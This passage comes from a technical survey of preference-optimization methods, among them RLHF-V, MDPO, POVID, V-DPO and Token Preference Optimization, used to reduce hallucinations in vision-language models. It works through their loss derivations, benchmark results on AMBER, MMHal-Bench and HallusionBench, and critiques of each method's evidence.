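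This may even be an advantage with current data. Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on a filtered version of OLMo 3's own preference pairs. About half of the original dataset consists of delta-learning pairs, which are built without a judge. These pairs have no verdict to attribute to individual tokens, but a method can still protect whatever the rejected response has in common with the chosen one.

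To find out whether the distribution of the weights matters, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, GAW-PO's average, and the other drew weights at random between 0 and 1. They used β = 0.002, a setting so low that ordinary DPO broke down:

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
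| HumanEval+ (code) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |

Halving the penalty on every rejected token prevented most of the breakdown. Choosing the tokens by gradient added another 2.1 points on average, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+. The random control is harsher than it needs to be, because its weights range from 0 to 1 while GAW-PO's stay between 0.27 and 0.73. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights within each response would have been a closer comparison.

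The three versions were practically tied on MATH, even though solutions with correct steps but a wrong result motivated the method. Dutulescu and colleagues suggest that the weights matter most where rejected responses share a lot of correct structure with the chosen ones, as programs often do. Math solutions usually share such structure too, so this doesn't explain the tie.

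## Tying preference training to the image in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Its answers often contain hallucinations, statements that the image doesn't support. DPO seems well suited to reducing them, because a preference pair can contrast a true description with a false one. But the policy can often learn to tell the two descriptions apart without using the image, so several methods change the pairs, the loss or the token weights to make it rely on the image.

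### Why the text can override the picture

A typical vision-language model has three parts, as *HII-DPO* (2026) describes. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors. A projector maps these vectors into the language model's token-embedding space. The language model then generates the answer from the prompt and the projected image.

The language model has learned from text which words tend to occur together, and these associations can outweigh the picture. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) show this with a photo of a knife and a plate. They added noise to the photo and had the model complete a sentence that began by mentioning the knife. At a moderate level of noise, "fork" became more likely than "plate", although a person could still recognize the scene.

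The same tendency appears with clean images. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured how often models invented the ten most common objects of a scene, such as a couch or a remote control in a living room. For LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, the rate was 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% on pictures of living rooms. GPT-4V's rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%.

The prompt can also mislead a model. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) found that if a question contains a word such as "standing" and nobody in the image is standing, the model may answer as if someone were. Errors also come from the training data. Yu and colleagues point out that random cropping, a common way to add variety to training images, can remove objects that the accompanying text still mentions.

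### How the benchmarks count hallucinations

The AMBER benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 1,004 images, each with a hand-made list of the objects in it. The model describes each image, and a program compares the objects named in the description with the list. If a description names five objects and one isn't in the image, its CHAIR score is 20%. If the image's list has eight objects, the four correct ones give a Cover score of 50%. The Hal score is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object.

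Hal depends on how much a model describes. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR score than Qwen-VL, 4.6% against 5.5%, but a higher Hal score, 30.7% against 23.6%, because it described much more of each image. AMBER also includes yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and their relations. Its F1 score on these questions combines precision and recall for those whose right answer is "no", since many models answer "yes" too readily.

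MMHal-Bench, from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), has only 96 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human answer and a few object labels, scores it from 0 to 6 and flags any hallucinations. With so few questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 missed hallucinations because the object labels were incomplete, so they had people judge the answers.

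*HallusionBench* directly tests whether a model answers from the image or from its expectations. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, and edited 181 of those images to change the right answer. Ordinary accuracy scores each question separately, while a stricter measure gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for every version of its image. GPT-4V met the stricter standard only 31.4% of the time.

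### Pairs that the model can rank without looking

Write $v$ for the image. The log-probability of a response splits into a part that depends only on the text and a part that the image adds:

$$\log \pi(y \mid v, x) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid v, x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

DPO's margin depends on the sum, so training can widen it through either part. If a question asks for the color of a banana, and the chosen answer is "yellow" and the rejected one "blue", a model can learn this preference without using the photo. What it learns won't help when the banana in another photo is green.

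*MDPO*, a method for vision-language models that is unrelated to the mathematical method of the same name, began by testing whether DPO learns from the images. It trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without them. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. This suggests that DPO learned little from the images in these pairs. It doesn't prove that the trained model ignores images, since chosen responses can also be better in ways unrelated to the picture.

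In *V-DPO*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO and measured how far training shifted the difference in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated responses. The shift was 18.5 with the image and 7.6 without it, so about 40% of what the model learned about these response pairs didn't depend on the image.

DPO's effect on hallucination varies by model and benchmark. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested plain DPO as a baseline for its own method, which scores tokens by comparing a clean image with a noisy one. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, DPO raised accuracy on AMBER's questions from 71.7% to 77.5% but lowered accuracy on HallusionBench from 47.2% to 43.8%. On the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, DPO left AMBER accuracy unchanged at 86.5%.

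### Human corrections in RLHF-V

RLHF-V gets its visual signal from human annotators, who look at the image, find the wrong segments in a model's response and rewrite them. The corrected response is then treated as chosen and the original as rejected. Yu and colleagues collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, and the most common errors concerned objects (41%), positions (20%) and numbers (17%).

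The method then gives the tokens in corrected segments a higher weight. It replaces a response's log-probability with a weighted average, for both the policy and the reference model:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ is 5. In a 100-token response with ten corrected tokens, those ten carry 36% of the total weight instead of 10%.

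Yu and colleagues had people look for hallucinations in responses to 146 prompts. Their starting model was Muffin, with 13 billion parameters in its language model:

| Training | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuning on human-written answers to questions about images | 65.1% |
| The same, then plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5% |
| The same, then weighted DPO on the corrections (RLHF-V) | 55.5% |

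Supervised fine-tuning accounted for half of the total improvement, and plain DPO for most of the rest. The token weights added two points, or three responses out of 146. When Gu and colleagues reproduced RLHF-V on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it answered 79.2% of AMBER's questions correctly, against 83.2% for plain DPO. The two methods did about equally well on MMHal-Bench.

The small effect makes sense because the two responses differ only in the corrected segments, so plain DPO already acts mostly on the errors. Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as training on 2,200 ordinary ranked pairs from an earlier project.

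Corrections can still fail if the policy would be unlikely to write them. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO's success depends largely on whether the pairs resemble the reference model's own output. Their method, OPA-DPO, has an expert correct the model's responses, then aligns both the originals and the corrections with what the reference model would write before applying DPO. With 4,800 examples, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER by 13.26% more than the previous best method, which used 16,000. This is consistent with the advantage of fresh samples in text-only training.

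### Comparing two images instead of two responses

MDPO makes the image the only difference within a pair. It keeps the chosen response and compares its log-ratio under the true image $v$ with its log-ratio under a damaged image $v'$, a random crop covering less than 20% of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v', x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v', x)}\right)$$

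The text is identical on both sides, so any preference based on text alone cancels out. The policy can widen the margin only by making the response depend more on the image.

To prevent likelihood displacement, MDPO also adds an anchor, which pushes the chosen response's implicit reward above zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v, x)}\right)$$

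With β = 0.1, the anchor loss is 0.97 at a log-ratio of −5 and 0.47 at +5. The anchor weakens as the response becomes more probable, unlike the fixed-weight likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added for mathematics. The full loss is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss, the image loss and the anchor.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
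|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with MDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with MDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

MDPO reduced hallucination in both models. Bunny improved partly by describing less, as the drop in Cover shows, but the share of named objects that were invented also fell, from 7.9% with DPO to 4.9%. About half of Bunny's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from one category of twelve questions with a false premise about the image, on which its score rose from 1.50 to 4.17.

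In an ablation on Bunny, removing the image comparison hurt performance more than removing the anchor. The MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.96 to 2.36 without the comparison and to 2.50 without the anchor. The choice of damaged image also matters. On Object HalBench, 27.0% of image descriptions contained invented objects when training used crops, compared with 40.7% when it used unrelated images. Unrelated images are probably so easy to reject that the policy can learn to do so without attending to detail.

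### Provoking false answers with noise

POVID, a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses damaged images to generate rejected text. It starts with 17,000 existing image prompts and treats the original answers as chosen. GPT-4V then inserts plausible errors into each answer, such as an object that often appears alongside those in the picture, a wrong color, or a wrong relation between two objects. The first stage trains the model on these pairs with DPO for three epochs.

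The second stage adds the model's own errors. At each position, the policy sees a noisy version of the image and the chosen response up to that point, and POVID records the token it finds most probable. These tokens form a second rejected response, $y_n$. Because each prediction starts from the correct text, $y_n$ mostly matches the chosen response and differs where the noise made the model fall back on its expectations, as with "fork" for "plate". With $v_n$ for the noisy image and $y_g$ for GPT-4V's altered answer, the margin is

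$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v, x)} - \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_g \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_g \mid v, x)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_n \mid v_n, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_n \mid v_n, x)}$$

The last term lowers the probability of "fork" given the noisy image. Any benefit for clean images depends on the network's shared parameters. Also, "fork" can be a reasonable guess when the plate is hard to see.

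In Zhou and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of image descriptions with an invented object fell from 66.8% to 31.8%. Using only GPT-4V's errors lowered it to 39.6%, and using only the noisy images lowered it to 50.4%. Other evaluations found much smaller gains. *MDPO* cites results on Object HalBench in which POVID lowered the rate only from 53.6% to 48.1%. When Gu and colleagues tested the published model on AMBER's questions, its F1 score was 74.7, up from 74.3 before training.

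Inserted errors may also be recognizable from the text alone, particularly if GPT-4V has a distinctive way of writing them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) has the model insert errors into its own answers, which should at least reduce differences in style.

### Rewarding dependence on the image in V-DPO

Xie and colleagues build the image into the objective itself. They start from the RLHF objective and add a reward for giving different answers with and without the image:

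$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(v, x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid v, x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid v, x)\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid v, x) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

To estimate the answer without an image, they replace the image's vectors with zeros. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the amounts by which the image raises the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If $u$ is DPO's margin, V-DPO's margin is

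$$u - \alpha\,(g_w - g_l)$$

Subtracting the image's contribution keeps the gradient large for longer on pairs where the image favors the chosen response. Suppose β = 0.1, $u$ = 0.5 and the image favors the chosen response by 8. With α = 0.025, the setting for synthetic data, the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the gradient factor rises from 0.038 to 0.043.

Xie and colleagues block the gradient through $g_w$ and $g_l$ to keep training stable. The update for a pair therefore has the same direction as in DPO, and the image affects only its strength. In this form, V-DPO weights pairs rather than tokens, and its gradient does not directly increase the response's dependence on the image.

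They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two datasets of 5,000 pairs. One contained human corrections from RLHF-V. For the other, language models proposed unlikely changes to photos, such as replacing the cake a couple is cutting with a pile of rocks, and an image generator made the changes. The second dataset includes pairs with two answers to one image and pairs with two images for one answer.

| Data and loss | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
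|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.7 | 62% | 48.2% |
| Human corrections, DPO | 80.9 | 60% | 51.3% |
| Human corrections, V-DPO | 81.6 | 56% | 51.6% |
| Edited images, DPO | 83.1 | 59% | 55.5% |
| Edited images, V-DPO | 83.5 | 53% | 55.3% |

The new objective adds less than a point on AMBER and almost nothing on HallusionBench. Its lead on MMHal-Bench is about four to six questions. Switching from human corrections to edited images helped more on AMBER and HallusionBench, even with plain DPO.

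The measured shifts also suggest that V-DPO has a limited effect. On pairs with two answers to one image, it reduced the shift that didn't need the image from 7.6 to 6.4, but the shift in the image's contribution was 11.1, about the same as DPO's 11.3. On pairs with two images, V-DPO increased the shift in the image's contribution from 9.4 to 11.0.

### Detectors that check each token or claim

A trained detector can locate hallucinations in new text without human corrections. An early detector, in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023), scored whole sentences or parts of sentences. The detector in *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) scores every token.

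A text-only Llama model made small changes to correct captions and answers, such as turning one duck into four or swapping left and right. The changed tokens were labeled bad and the rest good. The detector is a vision-language model whose output layer gives the probability that each token is good instead of predicting the next token.

With an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector labeled 98.9% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of tokens are good, so labeling every token good would also score above 95%. Average precision on the bad tokens, which measures how well the detector ranks them ahead of good ones, was only 45.7%, though still higher than GPT-4o's 19.7%. The detector judged whole responses correctly 88.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a model trained on one label per response.

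Marking the location of an error helps a model correct it. TLDR flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V. When the suspect tokens were marked, GPT-4V revised 21 captions, and human judges rated 12 of them better and two worse. Without the marks, it revised 15, and the judges rated two better and two worse. Marked tokens also cut the time people needed to correct a caption from 111 seconds to 33.

Fu and colleagues didn't use these scores in DPO or PPO, but they found that training the detector also improved the model underneath. They put the original output layer back on a 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma model and kept a quarter of the weight change from training. The share of hallucinated tokens fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. However, they used TLDR to count those tokens, so this figure partly measures whether the model had learned to produce text that its own detector accepts. Scores on separate tests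 of counting and spatial relations rose by about two points, but keeping the full weight change ruined performance on both.

Reinforcement learning can use a detector more directly, because it needs scores for responses the policy has just written. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* introduces Perceval, which extracts the claims about the image from a response, checks each one against the image and returns the wrong ones. Training combines this feedback with rewards for correct final answers, which can't show where in the reasoning the model misread the image.

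*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead leaves the main model unchanged and trains only a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, which adjusts the main model's choice of each token during generation. Training takes little compute, but the reward model has to run every time the main model answers a question.

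## Token Preference Optimization and its reward for tokens that depend on the image

Token Preference Optimization (TPO) trains a vision-language model on ordinary preference pairs and rewards each token based on how much its score depends on the image. It measures this by comparing the model's scores for a clean image and a noisy one, so it needs neither human marks on individual errors nor a trained detector. Gu and colleagues published the method in December 2024 and revised it for a conference in November 2025. They designed it to emphasize visual-anchored tokens, whose scores change markedly when noise corrupts the image. But the loss pushes nearly all tokens to depend more on the image, and it pushes strongly anchored tokens the least.

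### From a noisy image to a token reward

The comparison between a clean and a noisy image comes from visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a method introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). VCD leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its choice of tokens during generation, favoring those that score higher with the clean image than with the noisy one. TPO uses the same comparison during training:

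1. Before training, a program makes a noisy copy of each image by mixing in random noise.
2. The model processes each response twice, once with the clean image $v$ and once with the noisy image $v_c$. Both passes give a logit for every token in the response.
3. Subtracting the noisy-image logit from the clean-image logit gives the token's visual-anchored score, $s$.
4. The logistic function turns $s$ into a reward, $c$.

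Writing $z$ for the logit, the score and the reward are

$$s_t = z(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - z(y_t \mid v_c, x, y_{<t})$$

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_t) & \text{if the response is chosen} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_t) & \text{if the response is rejected} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the image shows a plate, and the token "plate" has a logit of 18 with the clean image and 15 with the noisy one. Then the score $s$ is 3 and $\sigma(s)$ is 0.95, so the reward is 1.45 in a chosen response and 0.55 in a rejected one. A token such as "a" may have the same logit with both images. Its score is then 0, and its reward is 1 in either response.

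The scores come from the current policy, so the rewards change as the policy learns. Gu and colleagues call this self-calibration.

### How the reward enters the loss

TPO multiplies each token's probability by its reward, under both the policy and the reference model, and uses these products in place of the probabilities in DPO's loss. The logarithm turns the products into sums. If $\ell_t$ is the token's ordinary log-ratio, its contribution becomes

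$$\ell_t + \log \frac{c_{\theta,t}}{c_{\mathrm{ref},t}}$$

where $c_\theta$ is the reward computed with the policy and $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the one computed with the reference model. The margin is β times the total for the chosen response minus β times the total for the rejected one.

The weighted losses for text multiply each log-ratio by a weight, so a weight of 1.45 would turn a log-ratio of 2 for "plate" into 2.9. TPO leaves the log-ratio at 2, and the reward adds a separate term.

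At the start of training, that term is zero for every token because the policy and the reference model are identical. Both give "plate" a reward of 1.45, and the logarithm of 1.45/1.45 is 0. If training raises the policy's score for "plate" from 3 to 5, its reward rises to 1.49, and the added term is 0.03. If the score for "a" rises by the same amount, from 0 to 2, its reward rises from 1 to 1.38, and the added term is 0.32. So "a", which had nothing to do with the image, adds more than ten times as much to the margin as "plate".

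### Problems with the derivation

The derivation treats the product of probability and reward as the probability under a new policy, but these products don't add up to 1. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% and rewards of 1.45 and 1, the products add up to 1.27. Dividing by that total would fix this, but, as in TDPO's derivation, the totals wouldn't cancel between the two responses.

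The reward also depends on whether a response is chosen or rejected, so the same token after the same text has two different "probabilities" under the new policy. But DPO's derivation needs a single policy that assigns probabilities to both responses.

Another step replaces the log-sigmoid of a sum with a sum of log-sigmoids, which isn't valid. For example, $\log \sigma(0.5 + 0.5)$ is −0.31, while $\log \sigma(0.5) + \log \sigma(0.5)$ is −0.95. TPO's loss can still be useful for training, but experiments have to show that it is.

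### What the added term trains

The loss falls when rewards rise in the chosen response and fall in the rejected one. A higher $s$ raises the reward of a chosen token and lowers that of a rejected token, because the formula for rejected tokens subtracts $\sigma(s)$. The added term therefore pushes $s$ up in both responses. The table gives the strength of this push without the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, which all tokens in a pair share. On the same scale, the ordinary log-ratio pushes each token's log-probability with a strength of 1.

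| Score $s$ | Reward if chosen | Reward if rejected | Push on $s$ if chosen | Push on $s$ if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

In a chosen response, a token with no measured link to the image gets a push eight times as strong as a token with a score of 3, which is roughly the opposite of emphasizing visual-anchored tokens.

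Gu and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. During training, the average score rose from 1.83 to 5.72 for nouns and adjectives, and from 0.90 to 4.87 for other words, so both groups gained about the same amount (3.9 and 4.0). At the initial averages, the rewards in a chosen response would be 1.36 for nouns and adjectives and 1.21 for other words. At the final averages, they would be 1.497 and 1.492, so the reward hardly distinguishes the two groups by the end of training.

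The paper also plots the rewards during training. Rewards for tokens in chosen responses approach the maximum of 1.5, and those in rejected responses approach the minimum of 0.5, which the paper interprets as the model learning to focus on visual information. But the loss directly favors these values, so reaching them mainly shows that the optimization worked.

In the rejected response, the added term can counteract DPO. Suppose the response mentions a "fork" that isn't in the picture, and the model gives "fork" a probability of 90% with either image, so $s$ is 0. DPO pushes the clean-image logit of "fork" down with a strength of 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, while the added term pushes it up with a strength of 0.25 and pushes the noisy-image logit down equally hard. The net push on the clean-image logit is upward, so the loss can make a confident hallucination more likely. The real effect is probably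 smaller, because the network processes both images with the same parameters and the two pushes of 0.25 partly cancel.

However, Gu and colleagues trained on about 5,000 human corrections from RLHF-V, and most tokens in that data aren't errors. Before the first correction in a pair, the ordinary log-ratios of the two responses cancel. TPO's added terms don't cancel, because both push $s$ up, so much of the extra training signal comes from text that is the same in both responses.

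This makes TPO similar to MDPO, which compares a true image with a damaged one. Making accurate text depend more on the image could well reduce hallucination, even if it doesn't help identify which tokens led to the annotator's verdict.

### What the score measures

The score may also rise without any change in how the model uses the image. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If training raised every logit by 4 with the clean image and left the logits with the noisy image unchanged, every token's score would rise by 4, but the model would give the same answers as before. The nearly equal gains for nouns and other words are consistent with such a shift but don't prove that it happened.

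Comparing probabilities avoids this problem because a uniform shift in the logits doesn't change them. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measures a token's dependence on the image by the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without the image. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) uses a similar measure on a model's reasoning about geometry problems and finds that 3.2% of the tokens account for 74.1% of the total dependence. If image descriptions are similar, a method that really targeted visual-anchored tokens would act on a small part of each response.

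Attention gives some independent evidence that TPO changes how the model uses the image. After training, response tokens attended more to the image, especially words such as "table" and "cord". But in an incorrect answer from before training, hallucinated words such as "USB" and "cloud" also attended strongly to the image, so high attention doesn't show that the model read the image correctly.

A high score doesn't show that a token is true, either. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between clean-image and noisy-image logits as VCD uses it. They asked models whether an object was in a picture, then ranked the "yes" answers by how far VCD's adjustment moved them away from "yes". A false "yes" ranked above a true one 52.3% of the time, which is about chance. In image captions,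 the adjustment favored the names of invented objects as often as it suppressed them, and replacing it with random numbers of similar size worked at least as well.

These were tests of decoding. TPO is less exposed to the problem because the human corrections already indicate which response is better, and the score is only needed to find tokens that depend on the image. But noise is an imprecise way to find them. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that noise makes a model overlook parts of an image at random. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B counted four uncut fruits in the original picture, but three, two and none after 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise. A token's score may therefore depend partly on which details the noise hid.

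### Results compared with DPO

Gu and colleagues report gains of up to 20.4% in AMBER's F1 score, but this is a relative gain over the model before any preference training. It comes from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, whose F1 score rose from 73.1 to 88.0. Plain DPO on the same data had already reached 86.9. These are the scores for DPO and TPO:

| Model | AMBER F1, DPO | AMBER F1, TPO | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, DPO | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, TPO |
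|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.1 | 85.0 | 58.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 86.9 | 88.0 | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.0 | 89.9 | 28.1% | 18.8% |

On AMBER, TPO's advantage shrinks as the starting model gets stronger, and it disappears with Qwen2-VL. AMBER has more than 15,000 samples, so the 2.9-point gain on the smallest LLaVA model is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But Gu and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

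The gains on MMHal-Bench look larger, but they amount to only seven of its 96 questions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, five on the 13-billion-parameter version and nine on Qwen2-VL. If the two sets of answers were independent, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors for Qwen2-VL and about one for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both methods answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question could be more precise. All three differences favor TPO, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

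The judge adds more uncertainty. MMHal-Bench counts any answer scored below 3 out of 6 as a hallucination, according to *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), so a one-point change in the judge's score can reclassify an answer. The judge also never receives the image, because the public version of GPT-4 accepted only text when *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* introduced the benchmark.

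On HallusionBench, where plain DPO had lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, TPO raised it from 47.2% to 50.2%. Nearly all of the improvement over the original model was on questions about edited images, where accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.4%. Accuracy on questions about unedited images fell slightly, from 42.6% to 41.8%. This fits the idea that TPO makes the model rely less on its expectations. However, Xie and colleagues reached a higher overall accuracy, 51.6%, with V-DPO.

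TPO took 1 hour 57 minutes to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 1 hour 24 minutes for DPO. Most of the extra time goes into computing logits for the noisy images. TPO also helped little when the dataset was small. The model's AMBER F1 score was 75.3 after training on 1,000 pairs, only one point higher than before training, and 83.4 after training on 3,000 pairs. Each run lasted four epochs, so the smaller datasets also meant fewer updates.

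### Reversing and removing the rewards

To test the design of the reward, Gu and colleagues applied it to only one of the two responses, and also reversed it, so that dependence on the image lowered the reward of chosen tokens and raised that of rejected ones. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with plain DPO for comparison:

| Training | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
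|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.1 | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| TPO | 85.0 | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| Reward on chosen tokens only | 84.5 | 56.3% | 50.4% |
| Reward on rejected tokens only | 84.8 | 53.1% | 49.9% |
| Reversed rewards | 80.7 | 64.6% | 48.6% |

The reversed version did worse than DPO on AMBER and MMHal-Bench, which Gu and colleagues take as support for their reward. The result shows that the direction matters, since the reversed loss pushes $s$ down in both responses and makes the text depend less on the image. Whether choosing particular tokens matters is still untested, and could be tested with a control that pushed every token's score up equally hard or one that shuffled the scores within each response.

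Rewarding only the tokens in rejected responses worked about as well on AMBER as the full method. Most of a rejected response in this dataset is accurate, so this result makes more sense if the reward helps by making the text in general depend more on the image than if it helps by identifying good tokens in good responses.

Gu and colleagues also tried other values for the constant 0.5 in the reward for chosen tokens. They call this constant $a$, and the reward for rejected tokens is $a + 1 - \sigma(s)$. They found that 0.5 worked best overall, and they explain that it gives a token with $s = 0$ a neutral reward of 1. But the loss uses only the ratio of the policy's reward to the reference model's, and this ratio starts at 1 for any value of $a$.

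The value of $a$ does change the strength of the push. With $a = 0$, the push on a rejected token's score grows toward 1 as the score rises, instead of fading. That may be why this setting did worse, with an F1 score of 83.0. With $a = 1$, the F1 score was 84.9 and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 49.0%, which means hallucinations on two fewer questions than with the default.

### Training without noise

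The amount of noise should matter a great deal if TPO depends on finding visual-anchored tokens. Gu and colleagues used 500 of 1,000 possible noise steps by default, arguing that this leaves the outline of the image but hides the details. Their noise schedule multiplies the original pixel values by one factor and adds random noise multiplied by another:

| Corrupted image | Factors for image and noise | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
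|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 1 and 0 | 82.6 | 58.3% | 49.4% |
| 250 steps | 0.99 and 0.15 | 84.5 | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| 500 steps | 0.86 and 0.50 | 85.0 | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| 750 steps | 0.53 and 0.85 | 85.0 | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| 999 steps | 0.29 and 0.96 | 85.0 | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| Blank white image | none | 82.7 | 55.2% | 49.3% |

Noise clearly helped on AMBER, but the results barely changed between 500 and 999 noise steps, so there is little evidence that a medium level works best. A blank image worked much less well, possibly because it is so easy to tell from the real one that many scores start high, where the added term has little effect. In MDPO, image crops similarly worked better than unrelated images.

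Without added noise, the two images should be the same, so every score would be 0, every reward would be 1, and TPO would be identical to DPO. The version without noise performed almost exactly like DPO on AMBER and MMHal-Bench. But on HallusionBench it scored 5.6 points higher than DPO, most of the full method's 6.4-point lead.

Gu and colleagues attribute the gain that remains without noise to re-encoding the image, which can change its pixels slightly. Such small changes should reveal very little about which tokens depend on the image. The reversed version also beat DPO on HallusionBench, by 4.8 points, although it pushes the scores in the opposite direction, so the lead on that benchmark is unlikely to come from the visual-anchored reward. It could come from variation between runs, an unusually poor DPO run or another difference in the training code. Repeating both methods with several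 seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

### Weighting the log-ratios by their link to the image

A later method trained on RLHF-V's corrections does multiply the log-ratios by weights. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *CAT-PO*, avoid noisy images altogether and estimate each token's link to the image from three signals inside the model: how much attention the token pays to the image, how concentrated that attention is, and how similar the token's embedding is to the part of the image it attends to. They combine these into a relevance score $T$ between 0 and 1. The weights are

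$$\omega_{w,t} = \lambda + T_{w,t}, \qquad \omega_{l,t} = \lambda + 1 - T_{l,t}$$

where λ is a base weight. A token with a strong link to the image counts more in a chosen response, and one with a weak link counts more in a rejected response. CAT-PO also adds a KL penalty at each token, scaled by the same weights.

When the two responses begin with the same text, these weights have the side effect that the log-ratios of the shared tokens no longer cancel. Suppose "the" has a relevance of 0.1 in both responses. Its weight is then 0.8 higher in the rejected response, so training lowers its probability even though the word is correct. If "plate" has a relevance of 0.7, its weight is 0.4 higher in the chosen response, so training raises its probability. The KL penalty limits both changes.

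On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CAT-PO's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 42.0%, compared with 51.0% for TPO, a difference of about nine questions. The two methods were close on AMBER's questions, where CAT-PO had a higher F1 score (85.3 against 85.0) but lower accuracy (78.0% against 79.3%). With the 13-billion-parameter model, both had an F1 score of 88.0.

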